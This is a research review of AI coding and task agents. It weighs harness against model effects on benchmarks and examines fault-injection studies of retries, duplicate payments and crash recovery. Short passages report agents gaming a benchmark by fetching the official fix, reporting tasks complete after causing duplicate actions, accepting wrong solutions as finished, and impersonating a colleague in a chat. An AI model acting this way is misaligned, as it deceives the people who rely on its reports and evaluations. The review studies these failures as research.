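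All 11 agents in the study by Barbaste and colleagues use some version of ReAct, the basic loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting. Seven of the 13 agents in Rombaut's study use it as their main structure. But 11 of those 13 combine several patterns, such as running tests and repairing whatever fails, or exploring alternative solutions as branches of a tree. An agent that searches a tree has a good deal of decision logic in ordinary code, which is another reason not to apply Claude Code's ratio to agents in general.

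None of the eleven agents is built on a general-purpose agent framework such as LangChain. Their developers wrote their own loops, which makes sense if the loop is the easy part to build. Seven of the eleven handle long conversations by having a model summarize them once the context passes a threshold.

The agents in Rombaut's sample nevertheless differ most in how they handle context, with seven distinct strategies for shortening it. The number of tools the model can call ranges from none in Aider, where the user directs all navigation, to 37 in Moatless Tools. Rombaut argues that designs converge where outside constraints dominate, as with formats for editing files, and diverge where nobody knows the best answer yet. If that's right, managing context and state probably still takes a lot of trial and error, which line counts don't measure.

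The studies disagree about isolation. Rombaut lists it as something agents converge on, but five of the eleven agents in Barbaste and colleagues' study have no built-in sandbox, and Claude Code's is off by default. The difference probably comes from the samples. Barbaste and colleagues point out that Rombaut's leans towards agents built to run benchmarks, while theirs contains more products that people run on their own computers.

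Hu found that moderate isolation was common across the 70 projects but rigorous auditing was rare. Projects with stronger execution environments also tended to have more structured rules about what agents may do, but greater capability did not reliably come with more mature governance. A company choosing a framework for the invoice agent therefore can't assume that one with many features will let its accountant audit the payments.

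Hu's sample can't show that infrastructure dominates agents in general, because the search terms included "harness", "agent framework" and "agent platform". Projects that match those words mostly supply infrastructure and leave the task to the user.

### From lines of code to work

All of these studies also omit some infrastructure. None of the three comparisons treats triggers, monitoring or deployment as a separate dimension, though they touch on parts of each. A company's alarms, server settings and bank credentials usually sit outside the agent's repository, and many of them are purchased services rather than code. The leaked Claude Code source does contain KAIROS, a background mode that prompts the model at intervals and lets it decide whether to act or sleep, but Liu and colleagues could not confirm that Anthropic had switched it on.

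The core pipeline can also sit outside the code. Since mid-2026, Codex has received its main prompts from OpenAI's servers, with a separate version for each model, and the copy in the program is only a fallback. OpenAI can therefore change how the agent approaches a task without changing the repository. The leak also contained no model weights, and line counts leave out the data, computing power and research behind a capable model.

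Line counts are a poor guide to value even within the harness. Codex and Gemini CLI both have sandboxes for Linux, macOS and Windows, but Gemini CLI needs far less code for them because it relies more on existing tools. OpenHands, another open-source coding agent, once shipped ten ways of condensing a conversation and now has three. Barbaste and colleagues take this as a sign that most of the specialized versions were unnecessary. If so, a line count taken before the cut would have overstated how much infrastructure the agent needed.

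Who wrote the code also matters. Anthropic's engineers wrote Claude Code's permission system once, and every customer can use it. Barbaste and colleagues describe harnesses turning into platforms that other software can build on, and OpenHands can already run Claude Code, Codex or Gemini CLI as interchangeable parts. If the invoice company builds on one of these, it may write a payment tool, a page of rules and a prompt, and its repository will look very different from Anthropic's. Most of the code its agent runs on would still be infrastructure, but the company might spend most of its own time working out when an invoice matches an order.

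The evidence supports a modest version of the claim. In the large agents, the loop is a small part of the program, and builders have written a great deal of software around it. The percentages in these studies don't reliably measure how much, and none of the studies measured hours of work.

Nearly all the detailed evidence also comes from coding agents, which are unusual in that they can often run tests to check their work and use version control to undo it. The invoice agent can do neither with a payment. Liu and colleagues found that OpenClaw and Claude Code handle many of the same design questions differently. OpenClaw concentrates on who may contact the assistant, whereas Claude Code evaluates each action. An accounts department would need both kinds of control, as well as reconciliation against the bank, which a coding agent doesn't need.

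## Experiments that change the harness or the model

Researchers can't tell from a harness's source code whether it makes an agent better at its task, so they change either the harness or the model, keep the other fixed, and compare benchmark scores. Most use SWE-bench Verified or Terminal-Bench. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects, and an agent solves an issue if its changes make the project's hidden tests pass. Terminal-Bench consists of command-line tasks, from compiling software to breaking ciphers.

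These experiments are the best evidence on whether infrastructure explains more of the variation in task success than the model does. Their results appear to conflict. The harness accounts for 88% of the variation in scores in one experiment, while the model accounts for 88% in an analysis of a public leaderboard.

### The Binding Constraint Thesis

Zhang and colleagues claim that harness variance often equals or exceeds model variance, which they call the Binding Constraint Thesis. They support it partly with an argument from control engineering. A model receives only the text that the harness selects, including any record of earlier calls. They conclude that error recovery is a property of the harness, and that a better model cannot make up for missing feedback. This goes too far, because even a very simple harness passes error messages to the model, and a better model can make better use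 of them.

Their statistical version splits the variance of the score $B$ into three parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(B) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_M\big[\mathbb{E}_H[B]\big]}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_H\big[\mathbb{E}_M[B]\big]}_{\text{harness}} + \text{interaction}$$

The first part is the variance of the models' average scores, where each model's scores are averaged over all the harnesses. The second part is the variance of the harnesses' average scores, where each harness's scores are averaged over all the models. The remaining variance is the interaction, which arises because some pairs do better or worse than expected from the model and harness separately.

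To measure these parts, Zhang and colleagues ran three models in three harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, twice for each pair. The minimal harness kept the whole history in the context, passed on raw error messages and did not retry failed tool calls. The improved one shortened the history, offered fewer tools with briefer descriptions, and retried failures. The full one also made the agent check its work at every step, validated its output, and went back to a checkpoint if the agent got stuck in a loop. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved:

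| | GLM-5.1 | GPT-5.4 | Kimi K2.6 | Variance across models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 52.5 | 55.0 | 52.0 | 1.72 |
| Improved | 56.5 | 58.5 | 59.0 | 1.17 |
| Full | 65.5 | 63.5 | 60.5 | 4.22 |
| Variance across harnesses | 29.56 | 12.17 | 13.72 | |

The harness variance, the average of the bottom row, is 18.48. This is 7.8 times the model variance of 2.37, the average of the right-hand column. By the formula, the harness accounts for 88% of the variance in the same nine scores, the model for 3% and the interaction for 9%. GPT-5.4 scores highest in the minimal harness, Kimi K2.6 in the improved one and GLM-5.1 in the full one, though the leads are small.

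The design strongly favours a large ratio. Zhang and colleagues picked models that were almost tied on a public coding leaderboard, with scores of 45.4, 45.3 and 44.6, so little variance could come from the models. They also built a graded series of harnesses, the most minimal of which lacked retries and verification. Without that minimal harness, the ratio drops from 7.8 to about 3.3. The harness still has the larger effect, and for a company choosing among three nearly equal models this may be the relevant comparison. Zhang and colleagues don't claim that the ratio of 7.8 holds elsewhere.

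They also cite gaps between harnesses on public leaderboards. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench, six leading models scored within 4.9 points of each other in a standard harness, while Claude Opus 4.5 gained 9.5 points when it moved from that harness to Claude Code. On another leaderboard, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of tasks in one harness and 34% in another. A gap that large may have little to do with harness design, because in a different study one harness scored 19.1% with a bare-bones connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one.

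### Comparing finished products

METR, a non-profit that tests what AI agents can do, compared commercial harnesses with its own in February 2026. It measured each agent's time horizon, which is the length of task (in hours of skilled human work) that the agent completes about half the time. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in a plain ReAct loop, and GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe, a harness in which copies of the model propose several actions and rate them before each step.

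Neither Claude Code nor Codex did significantly better than the harness it was compared with. When METR repeatedly resampled its results to estimate the uncertainty, Claude Code beat the plain loop in 50.7% of samples and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Claude Code's half a million lines of code gave no measurable improvement over a simple loop on these tasks.

This may be unfair to the products, whose makers designed them for people who check in on the work. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering to do more "if you want", although there was no user. The researcher also thought the software connecting the products to the tests was still rough, and did not test the version of GPT-5 that OpenAI trained for Codex. But an invoice agent that runs at night has no user either, so the mismatch matters to anyone who plans to run these products unattended.

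Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, added a control that earlier comparisons lacked. An agent's score varies between identical runs, so they reran the same model in the same harness and used the difference as a baseline. They tested seven models, from small open ones to Claude Opus 5.5, in Claude Code, OpenCode and the one-tool mini-SWE-agent. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a rerun changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median. Changing the harness also changed 13%, and changing the model changed 26%.

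No harness was reliably better across the seven models. On a larger set of mostly easier tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 points over four models, give or take about one point. The choice of model made a larger difference: the weakest solved 10 of the 45 hard tasks and the strongest solved 38. *RIFT* (2026), a benchmark in which agents reconstruct simulated worlds in code, shows a similar gap with a more recent model. GPT-6 Astra scored 42.5 and two smaller models scored 25.4 and 22.4, all in the same one-tool harness.

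The rerun also showed that chance can affect which harness solves a task. Liu and Han checked whether the tasks that only one harness solved stayed with that harness when they ran everything again. Of twelve such tasks, five did and seven went to the other harness, which is what chance would produce. *What Compact MoE Models Reveal About Coding Harnesses* (2026) reports that one model solved almost the same number of issues in two harnesses, yet each harness succeeded on dozens of issues that the other missed. Given the rerun, that result may not mean that the harnesses have different strengths.

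Liu and Han found that about 7% of outcomes changed on a rerun for one model on the easier tasks. At that rate, two runs over 100 tasks should typically differ by two or three points. The nine pairs of runs in the grid by Zhang and colleagues each differed by at most one point, which is surprisingly little.

Some harness effects remain under this control, but they are specific to particular pairs of harness and model. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode solved 8 to 9 points fewer of the easier tasks than the other two harnesses. The probable cause is how it handled replies that hit the length limit. Claude Code prompted the model to continue after such a reply, but OpenCode did not, and 33 of the 34 OpenCode attempts that ended this way failed. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, however, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard tasks. A company that chose its harness from tests on a different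 model could therefore easily choose the wrong one.

The same thing may happen outside coding. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested whether agents followed a bank's conduct rules, using four models in five harnesses. Average compliance across the models ranged from 87.3% to 92.1%, depending on the harness. But one model followed the rules in 93.6% of cases when a reviewer checked its answers, and in only 82.1% when it had to search for the policy itself. Another model was about equally compliant in all five harnesses. The evidence that the harness affects some models more than others falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance ($p = 0.07$). Still, it would be prudent to put the invoice agent's payment rules in its prompt rather than in a folder it has to search.

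### Tokens and kinds of failure

Harnesses with similar success rates can use very different numbers of tokens. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) tested two models in three open-source harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. With the same model, success rates differed by 0 to 8 percentage points between harnesses, but OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose.

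I doubt the 40-fold difference in tokens. With one of the models, Goose's count averages only about 750 tokens per turn, which is hardly enough for the instructions and tool descriptions that a harness sends with every call, let alone the history, so its counter probably leaves something out. Vats and Golev acknowledge that Goose reports only a total and that differences in counting may explain part of the gap. The other two harnesses differed by less than twofold. Vats and Golev also equate 40 times the tokens with 40 times the bill, but providers usually charge much less for text they have just processed, and most of an agent's input is repeated history.

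Liu and Han calculated costs from list prices, with those discounts included. The most expensive harness cost under 10% more than the cheapest with some models, but three to four times as much with another. That model, GLM-5.3-Flash, cost 4.28 yuan per solved task in Claude Code and 1.36 in OpenCode, and Claude Code didn't solve detectably more tasks. Part of the reason is that Claude Code sends 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every call, compared with 800 for mini-SWE-agent. Over the invoice agent's 200 calls a night, that comes to 3.3 million tokens versus 160,000. With another model, though, mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens of any harness despite its short instructions, because it needed 141 steps where Claude Code needed 104, and its history grew with each one.

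Success rates also don't show how agents fail. In the tests by Vats and Golev, Goose mostly stopped when it was stuck. OpenHands more often kept going, and accepted a wrong solution as finished in 6 of 50 tasks with one model and 8 of 50 with the other. The other two harnesses never did this. A benchmark scores both kinds of failure as zero. At the invoice company, an agent that stops leaves an invoice for the manager to look at, while one that accepts a wrong match pays the wrong supplier.

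### What the leaderboards imply

Running every model in every harness is expensive, but public leaderboards already contain hundreds of combinations. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, analysed them with a method that examiners use to separate the ability of students from the difficulty of questions. They treat an agent's ability as the sum of a model's ability and a scaffold's. Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, adds a term for the particular pair. If $P$ is the probability that the agent solves a task, then

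$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \text{model} + \text{scaffold} + \text{pair} - \text{difficulty of the task}$$

Using 166 public runs from the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, Bulut estimated that the model accounted for 53% of the variance in ability, the scaffold for 38%, and the specific pairing of the two for 9%.

The 38% is not trustworthy, because 93 of the 111 models appear in only one scaffold. If a company submits its own model in its own scaffold and nobody else uses either, the result can't show how much each contributed, so the statistical model has to divide the credit by assumption. Bulut repeated the analysis on the 35 runs in which every model appeared in at least two scaffolds and every scaffold with at least two models. In those runs, the model accounted for 81%, the scaffold for 14% and the particular pairing for 5%. With so few runs, the scaffold's share could be anywhere from 2%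 to 39%.

Terminal-Bench 2.0 is better suited to the question because more of its models appear in several scaffolds and most entrants attempt each task five times. Across 143 runs with 62,682 attempts, the model accounted for 88% of the variation, the scaffold for 8%, and the particular combination of the two for 4%. The estimate of the model's share is much less uncertain here, ranging from 82% to 93%.

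Accounting for the scaffold also improved forecasts only slightly. When Bulut predicted a run's Terminal-Bench score from the average of the same model's other runs, the error was 4.9 points. The full method, which also accounts for the scaffold, had an error of 4.1 points. Both figures are for runs whose model and scaffold had each appeared in other runs.

These comparisons are observational, because teams choose which model to put in which scaffold. They presumably submit combinations that work well, so a leaderboard contains few of the bad pairings that would make scaffolds look important. Small errors in the data can also have large effects. Two SWE-bench runs had corrupted result files, one of which marked every task as failed, and including them would have raised the variance of the pair term more than fivefold.

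### Why the answers differ

Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, ran a full grid of five open models and five released harnesses, with three runs of each pair. The 107 tasks include finding facts in long patient records and resolving a refused insurance claim across several websites, which is closer to the invoice agent's work than fixing Python. Their result lies between the two extremes:

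| Study | What it compared | Model | Harness | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 3 nearly equal models, 3 harnesses built to differ | 3% | 88% | 9% |
| Bulut, all SWE-bench Verified runs | 111 models, 65 harnesses, little overlap | 53% | 38% | 9% |
| Bulut, overlapping runs only | 10 models, 10 harnesses | 81% | 14% | 5% |
| Bulut, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 55 models, 45 harnesses | 88% | 8% | 4% |
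| Wang and colleagues | 5 open models, 5 released harnesses | 58% | 12% | 12% |

In the last row, the remaining 18% comes from differences between repeated runs. The percentages are not strictly comparable, because Bulut measures ability on the logarithmic scale above, while the other two use scores directly.

A variance share depends on which models and harnesses a study includes, so most of these figures can be correct at once. Bulut used SWE-bench runs that date from October 2023 to September 2026 and solve between 0.4% and 79.2% of tasks. The model was bound to explain much of the variance in data that covers three years of progress, which Zhang and colleagues deliberately excluded from their study.

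The paper's own table shows that the result is sensitive to which models are tested. Adding a fourth model that scored 20 points below the average of the other three in each harness would barely change the average harness variance, from 18.5 to 18.0, but would raise the average model variance from 2.4 to about 77. The ratio would go from 7.8 to 1 in favour of the harness to about 4 to 1 in favour of the model. A fourth model only about nine points below the average would make the two variances equal.

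Wang and colleagues saw something similar in real data. With all five models included, changing the model affected scores more than changing the harness in every kind of task. For questions about long patient records, the ratio of harness variance to model variance was 0.64 with all five models and 1.45 with only three of them.

Zhang and colleagues also treat the interaction between harness and model inconsistently. At one point they claim that the harness and the interaction together outweigh the model, but their test for refuting the thesis compares the average variance across harnesses with the average variance across models. Wang and colleagues prove that the interaction adds equally to both averages, so it cancels out of that comparison. If a study attributed 40% of the variance to the model, 30% to the harness and 30% to the interaction, the thesis would pass by the first standard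 and fail by the second. Counting the interaction toward the harness seems arbitrary anyway, since changing either part can fix a bad pairing.

### Where a harness makes a large difference

The largest gains come from harnesses that remove an obstacle the model can't get past. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, gave the same model two configurations of one harness. The plain one kept the whole history and stopped when the context window was full. The other shortened old tool results as the window filled, and interrupted the model when it repeated a failing command. The table shows how many of the same 169 coding tasks each configuration solved:

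| Context window (tokens) | Plain | Managed |
|---|---|---|
| 20,480 | 43 | 72 |
| 43,008 | 76 | 87 |
| 262,144 | 102 | 101 |

Managing the context raised the score by 17 percentage points in the smallest window, where three other models also gained, but gave no gain in the largest. Enlarging the window helped more than improving the harness, raising the plain configuration from 43 tasks to 102, although Lewis ran the three windows at different times. Each configuration attempted each task only once, so the 11-task difference in the middle row could partly be noise, but the 29-task difference in the top row is probably too large for that. If each of the invoice agent's 200 calls adds 200 tokens, its history will reach 40,000 tokens by the end of the night, which would overflow the smallest window but fill barely a sixth of the largest.

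Wang and colleagues also found that many differences between harnesses were due to whether the agent finished. On two of their four kinds of task, scores on questions that every harness answered usually differed by only 2 to 6 points, while the share of questions answered differed by as much as 54 points. When they stopped a test harness with a limited context from summarizing old history, one model ran out of context in 67 of 72 browser tasks and its score fell by 39 points.

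Faulty harnesses account for much of the disagreement. A harness that cuts off replies, overflows the context or never submits an answer can make a capable model perform badly. Among harnesses without these faults, the differences are mostly small and depend on the model. The minimal harness in the grid by Zhang and colleagues had several such faults. In the logs, its agents often reached a plausible fix and then ran out of steps or lost track of earlier findings.

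The evidence is mixed on whether better models depend less on the harness. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) reviews an experiment on GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, in which changing the harness moved a model's score by up to 28 points. The researcher had predicted that stronger models would be less sensitive to the harness, but on the harder tasks the strongest model gained the most. The paper also reviews a comparison of ten models in two harnesses, in which more capable models gained less on bug fixes but more on open-ended coding work.

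### The machine underneath

Changing the computing resources can change a benchmark score even when the model and harness stay the same. In *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* (2026), Anthropic describes running Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six different resource allowances. The score differed by 6 percentage points between the smallest and the largest allowance ($p < 0.01$), more than the gap between many neighbouring entries at the top of the leaderboard.

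As Anthropic raised the allowance, the main effect up to three times the specified resources was fewer spurious failures, according to ZenML's summary of the work, *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026). An agent that briefly needs too much memory, for instance while installing a large package, may lose its whole attempt because the system kills the process. Beyond that point, the extra resources let agents solve tasks they could not solve before, for instance by using brute-force methods that need more memory. The 6 points therefore reflect both better reliability and a more powerful computer.

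The maintainers of Terminal-Bench responded in version 4.0 by using Anthropic's method to give each task enough resources that resource limits no longer affect the result. They also set an eight-hour limit on every task, which the leading models rarely or never reach. They removed eight tasks and fixed 19 others. Under a new numbering rule, any change to an agent's resources creates a new major version, and everyone must run the benchmark again. Most of the remaining errors come from models that refuse a task or exceed the output limit.

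Network access can matter even more than memory. In early runs by Liu and Han, agents could use the web, and in 71% of attempts with the DeepSeek and Qwen models they downloaded the project's official fix from GitHub. Allowing network access meant the benchmark measured searching rather than programming. Liu and Han discarded those runs and blocked the network.

### What the benchmarks leave out

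Good experimental practice removes much of what goes wrong in unattended work. Liu and Han don't score attempts that failed because of infrastructure faults. METR added retries for model requests that timed out, and restored points to correct answers that its scoring software had rejected because of stray spaces. Terminal-Bench gave tasks enough time and memory that agents seldom run out of either. These choices make sense for measuring what a model can do, but a company whose invoice agent stops when the server fails at 02:40 still has to deal with that night's invoices.

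Vats and Golev counted infrastructure errors as failures and had only one in each set of 50 attempts. That 2% rate is low for a short test on rented sandboxes, but at the same rate, infrastructure errors would make a nightly agent fail about seven times a year.

None of these benchmarks includes a missed scheduled run, a message that arrives twice, or a second run that begins before the first has finished. Researchers give each attempt a fresh environment and discard it afterwards, so an agent can't, for example, pay an invoice that it already paid in an earlier run. Some researchers have begun to inject crashes and duplicate deliveries, but the studies here did not.

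These experiments barely test permissions either. The agents work in sandboxes where they can delete or overwrite files without consequence, and the score usually depends only on the final state of the task. A harness that blocks dangerous commands or waits for a manager's approval gets no credit for doing so, and may lose points if it blocks something harmless or nobody answers. In the grid by Zhang and colleagues, only the full harness used a list of allowed actions, which the benchmark had no way to reward. The minimal and improved harnesses were permissive.

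The attempts are also short, with limits from 15 minutes in the tests by Vats and Golev to eight hours in Terminal-Bench 4.0. Over weeks or months, access tokens expire, suppliers change banks, providers replace models and an agent's notes go out of date. If the invoice company removed the session log and the idempotency keys from its harness, the agent would probably get the same score on every benchmark in these studies.

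## Experiments with crashes, retries and duplicate actions

Fault-injection experiments can show what goes wrong when an agent lacks a session log or idempotency key. Researchers deliberately cause a fault, such as hiding a reply from the agent or killing its process, and then check what happened in the outside world.

Researchers testing retries have to count the agent's actions, because the final result can look right even if the agent did something twice. In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026) gave a small Google model two simulated jobs, one of which was to record an invoice. At the highest fault level, the agent finished with a correct record in 96% of 25 runs but repeated an action in 76%. With software that checked whether the first attempt had worked before retrying, the agent repeated an action in 20% of runs.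 The comparison overstates the software's benefit, because the prompt for the agent without it said to retry without checking.

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) didn't count duplicate actions. It simulates only the easy kind of timeout, where the agent gets an error and the tool never runs, so a retry is always safe. Agents passed 98.75% of runs with timeouts and 93.75% with rate limits, where a service temporarily refuses requests because it has received too many. Gupta concludes that rate limits do the most harm, but with 80 runs per fault, the difference is only four runs.

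### Lost, late and repeated requests

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* compares how much duplicate actions depend on the model, the harness and the tool contract. The tool contract is what a service offers its callers, such as idempotency keys or a way to look up past actions. Nine models used six simulated services to do jobs such as billing customers and announcing a software release. Over 25,930 runs, the test software injected twelve kinds of fault and compared a ledger of what the services had done with what the task required.

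Four of the faults are obvious to the agent: a temporary overload, a rate limit, a lasting outage and a renamed field. These led to duplicates in only 0.4% of runs. With the other eight, the agent can't tell what happened. After a timeout, the service may never carry out the request, may have carried it out already and lost the reply, or may carry it out later, either after 90 seconds or after a random delay of up to two hours. A server error can mean that the action happened or that it didn't. The last two faults are a batch that stops halfway and a request that the network delivers twice.

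The table shows how often agents caused a duplicate under four of these faults. The stronger models include GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and the weaker ones are GPT-5.4 mini and Microsoft's MAI-Code-1.1-Flash.

| What the service did | What the agent saw | Six stronger models | Two weaker models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acted, but the reply got lost | Timeout | 0.5% | 18% |
| Acted, but returned an error | Server error | 8% | 47% |
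| Acted 90 seconds later | Timeout | 56% | 70–71% |
| Acted twice | Success | 74% | 75% |

After a timeout, the stronger models usually checked whether the action had gone through before retrying. This works when only the reply was lost, because the action is already on record, but it fails when the request is still on its way. The agent finds no record and sends the request again, and the action happens twice once the first request arrives.

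Some agents waited before trying again, but not long enough. All 123 that waited at least a minute and then repeated a late request caused a duplicate. Nearly all were using services that are slow to list completed actions. For example, the simulated mail service can take two minutes to list a sent message. If a delayed email goes out after 90 seconds, it may not appear until 210 seconds after the original request. An agent that waits the documented two minutes would then find nothing and send the email again.

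Agents caused duplicates more often with a lookup that could miss recent actions (28–31% of runs) than with no lookup (13%). Without a lookup, the stronger models usually asked a simulated on-call operator. This operator always knew what had happened and answered within 15 minutes, whereas the invoice company has nobody like that at 02:00.

### How much the model matters

The study separates faults that an immediate lookup can resolve from those it can't, which are late and repeated requests. In the first group, the model accounts for 53% of the explained variation in duplicates and the tool contract for 30%. In the second, the contract accounts for 81% and the model for 8%. In a separate comparison of three commercial harnesses and a minimal one, the harness accounts for 3% in the first group and nothing in the second.

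The researcher made this division after planning the study. The original analysis pooled all these faults and gave the model 9%, the contract 36% and the kind of fault 56%. The division is still more informative, because it shows that the model matters a lot for some faults and hardly at all for others.

Even so, the 8% understates how much models differ on late requests. GPT-6 Astra caused duplicates in 25% of those runs and Grok 4.7 in 72%. When agents didn't resend a late request, duplicates occurred in 1% of runs. A cautious model can therefore avoid the duplicate by leaving the action unresolved or asking a person. But when the network delivered a request twice, all eight models in the table had duplicate rates of 74% or 75%. The agent saw an ordinary success, so it had no reason to act differently.

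A better model also made up for a less careful prompt. Every task ended with a request to do each action exactly once. When that request was removed, duplicates on the faults that a lookup can resolve rose from 29% to 51% for the weaker models, but only from 4% to 7% for the stronger ones.

### Waiting, retrying and adding keys

The study proves that checking before a retry can't always prevent duplicates. Suppose a payment service doesn't accept idempotency keys and sets no limit on how long a request can stay in transit. If the first request is lost, an agent that guarantees the invoice gets paid must eventually send another, say after ten minutes. If the first request is instead delayed for an hour, the agent sees exactly the same things during those ten minutes, so it also sends a second request, and the supplier is paid twice. A better model can't prevent this, because the agent has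 no way to tell the two cases apart when it retries.

Waiting before checking works if the delay has a short, known limit. When every late request took 90 seconds, software that waited two minutes plus the listing lag prevented duplicates in 99% of runs. When delays were random and lasted up to two hours, waiting an hour prevented duplicates in only 84% of runs, and the average run took 50 simulated minutes.

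Idempotency keys worked much better. When the researcher changed the services to accept a key for every action that is unsafe to repeat, agents attached one in 98% of runs without special instructions, and duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. In late-request runs, none of the 432 retries that reused the original key caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates occurred when agents had sent the first request without a key or made up a new key for the retry. Having the harness create the key would prevent both mistakes.

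Automatic retries did the most damage. Many software libraries retry failed requests before the error reaches the model. Adding this behaviour lowered the share of runs that completed every action exactly once from 72% to 50%. In the earlier arithmetic for a 200-step run, retrying failed steps was the easiest way to improve reliability, but that assumed each retry was safe. This result also qualifies the finding that the harness barely matters, because a single retry setting changed the outcome far more than switching between the four harnesses did.

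A safeguard can also make a good model less careful. One piece of software told the model that it would check for earlier attempts before any identical retry, but this check couldn't detect requests in transit either. After this message, GPT-6 Sol asked the operator in 3% of late-request runs instead of 12%, and its duplicate rate rose from 50% to 71%.

In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as complete, so a manager who read only these reports would rarely have had a reason to check the bank account.

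The simulated services follow documented conventions, and the billing service's keys work like those of the payment company Stripe. But in the original setup, the services accepted keys for only two of the eleven kinds of action that are unsafe to repeat. The contract would probably matter less for a company whose suppliers, bank and email service all accept keys.

### Crashes and resumed runs

In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) recorded 96 model replies and fed them to different versions of the surrounding software while killing real processes on Windows and Linux. Because every version received the same replies, any difference in the results came from the infrastructure. When a process crashed after an action or a request arrived twice, three simple versions each repeated the action in 117 of 200 trials. The full version never repeated it. That version combined a log, idempotency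 keys and a check with the outside service after a crash.

Xu then removed only the check that runs after a crash. The keys still prevented duplicates, but after all 100 crashes that followed a completed action, the software couldn't determine whether the action had happened. An invoice agent in this state would have paid the supplier once but left the invoice marked as unresolved, so somebody would still have to contact the bank.

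The full version handled about one-seventh as many actions per second as the simplest one. The comparison included no model calls, so an agent that waits several seconds for each model reply would probably slow down much less. The test service was a small database that Xu controlled, but a real bank may be unable to give a clear answer after a crash.

Khan (2026), in *Resume Means Resume*, tested existing agent frameworks. The paper proposes a contract for software that pauses a run, perhaps to wait for a manager's approval, and resumes it later:

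- The run continues from the last recorded point, with the right state.
- A completed action doesn't happen again.
- If someone deliberately returns to an old decision and answers differently, the new answer counts.
- The software refuses to save invalid state.
- One approval permits one action.
- The same saved records always lead to the same recovery decision.

The run must also be able to finish. Otherwise, a framework that refused to resume anything would meet all six conditions.

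Khan described the contract in TLA+, a language that lets a program check every state a system can reach. The largest check covered 7.4 million distinct states and found no violation, and a machine-checked proof extended the result to runs of any size. When Khan added faults like those in real frameworks, the checker found the violations. This shows that software can satisfy all the conditions together. Whether a particular framework does is a separate question, which Khan tested on the versions available in July 2026:

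| Framework | What worked | What failed |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Resuming after an approval repeated nothing | Repeated completed work after a crash, ignored changed answers and saved invalid state |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Met all five conditions tested in its two-step approval pattern | A second pattern repeats earlier work, as its documentation warns |
| CrewAI | Neither of the two conditions tested on its checkpoints | Repeated completed work, although its documentation promises otherwise |
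| AutoGen AgentChat | Restoring repeated nothing, and it rejected corrupted state | No failure in the few conditions tested |
| pydantic-graph | Repeated nothing | Couldn't resume after a crash in the middle of a step |
| DBOS, a durable-execution engine | Met every condition tested | None found |

After a crash, CrewAI rebuilt its state from the beginning and ran a completed step again. This failure would be hard to notice, because CrewAI's own counter ended at the correct value and only a separate record of outside actions showed the repeat. If that step had paid a supplier, the company would have paid twice while its books showed one payment.

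LangGraph's approvals could also permit more than one action. Khan had between 2 and 16 processes resume the same paused run at about the same time. The 400 approvals should have led to 400 actions but led to 2,628. With 16 processes, one approval produced 16 actions every time. The risk lasts until the approved step finishes. If the invoice agent makes a ten-second model call before an $8,000 payment, a second delivery of the manager's click during that call could start a second payment, though a key at the bank would still stop it.

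Changing the model doesn't fix these faults, because they occur in code that runs before the model gets its next input. Khan confirmed this for one of them, in which LangGraph ignores changed answers, by testing it with two Claude models. The fault appeared in all 80 runs. Khan also proves that if a repeated click and a deliberate second decision send exactly the same message, neither the framework nor any other software can respond correctly to both. The message has to contain something that distinguishes them.

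These crashes are realistic, since Khan killed real processes running released software. The simultaneous approvals are more contrived, because one click could plausibly be delivered twice but not 16 times. Khan doesn't estimate how often any of these failures occurs in practice.

### Where errors enter a long run

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied 95 failed runs from two public collections, without injecting any faults. Most of the runs involved teams of agents answering research questions. Claude read the whole record of each run and identified the earliest error that led to the final failure.

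| Stage at which the error entered | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up the task | 13 | 14% |
| Planning | 24 | 25% |
| Carrying out an action | 34 | 36% |
| Interpreting the result | 10 | 11% |
| Checking the work | 9 | 9% |
| Recovering from a problem | 4 | 4% |
| Delivering the answer | 1 | 1% |

In runs from the larger collection, the median error occurred 18% of the way through. Three kinds of error accounted for 79% of all 95 runs: poor decisions despite adequate information (40 runs), invented facts or results (25), and misread or ignored observations (10). A better model would plausibly make fewer of all three. Faulty tool interfaces accounted for only seven runs and the outside environment for one.

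In 68 of the 95 runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only seven. Wang and colleagues give an example from another dataset, in which an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where a file was. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent 81 turns waiting for an answer.

The paper also considers which controls could have detected each error and reached the faulty part of the agent's state. An independent judge that reads the evidence the agent ignored could have done so in 74% of runs, a fixed statement of the task and its limits in 67%, checking beliefs against the environment in 43%, a rule for stopping stalled runs in 40%, and recording the source of each stored fact in 38%. Some runs count toward more than one of these figures. Restoring an earlier state would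 have been enough in only 35 runs, and only after something else had detected the error. In most of the others, the restored agent would have followed the same bad plan again.

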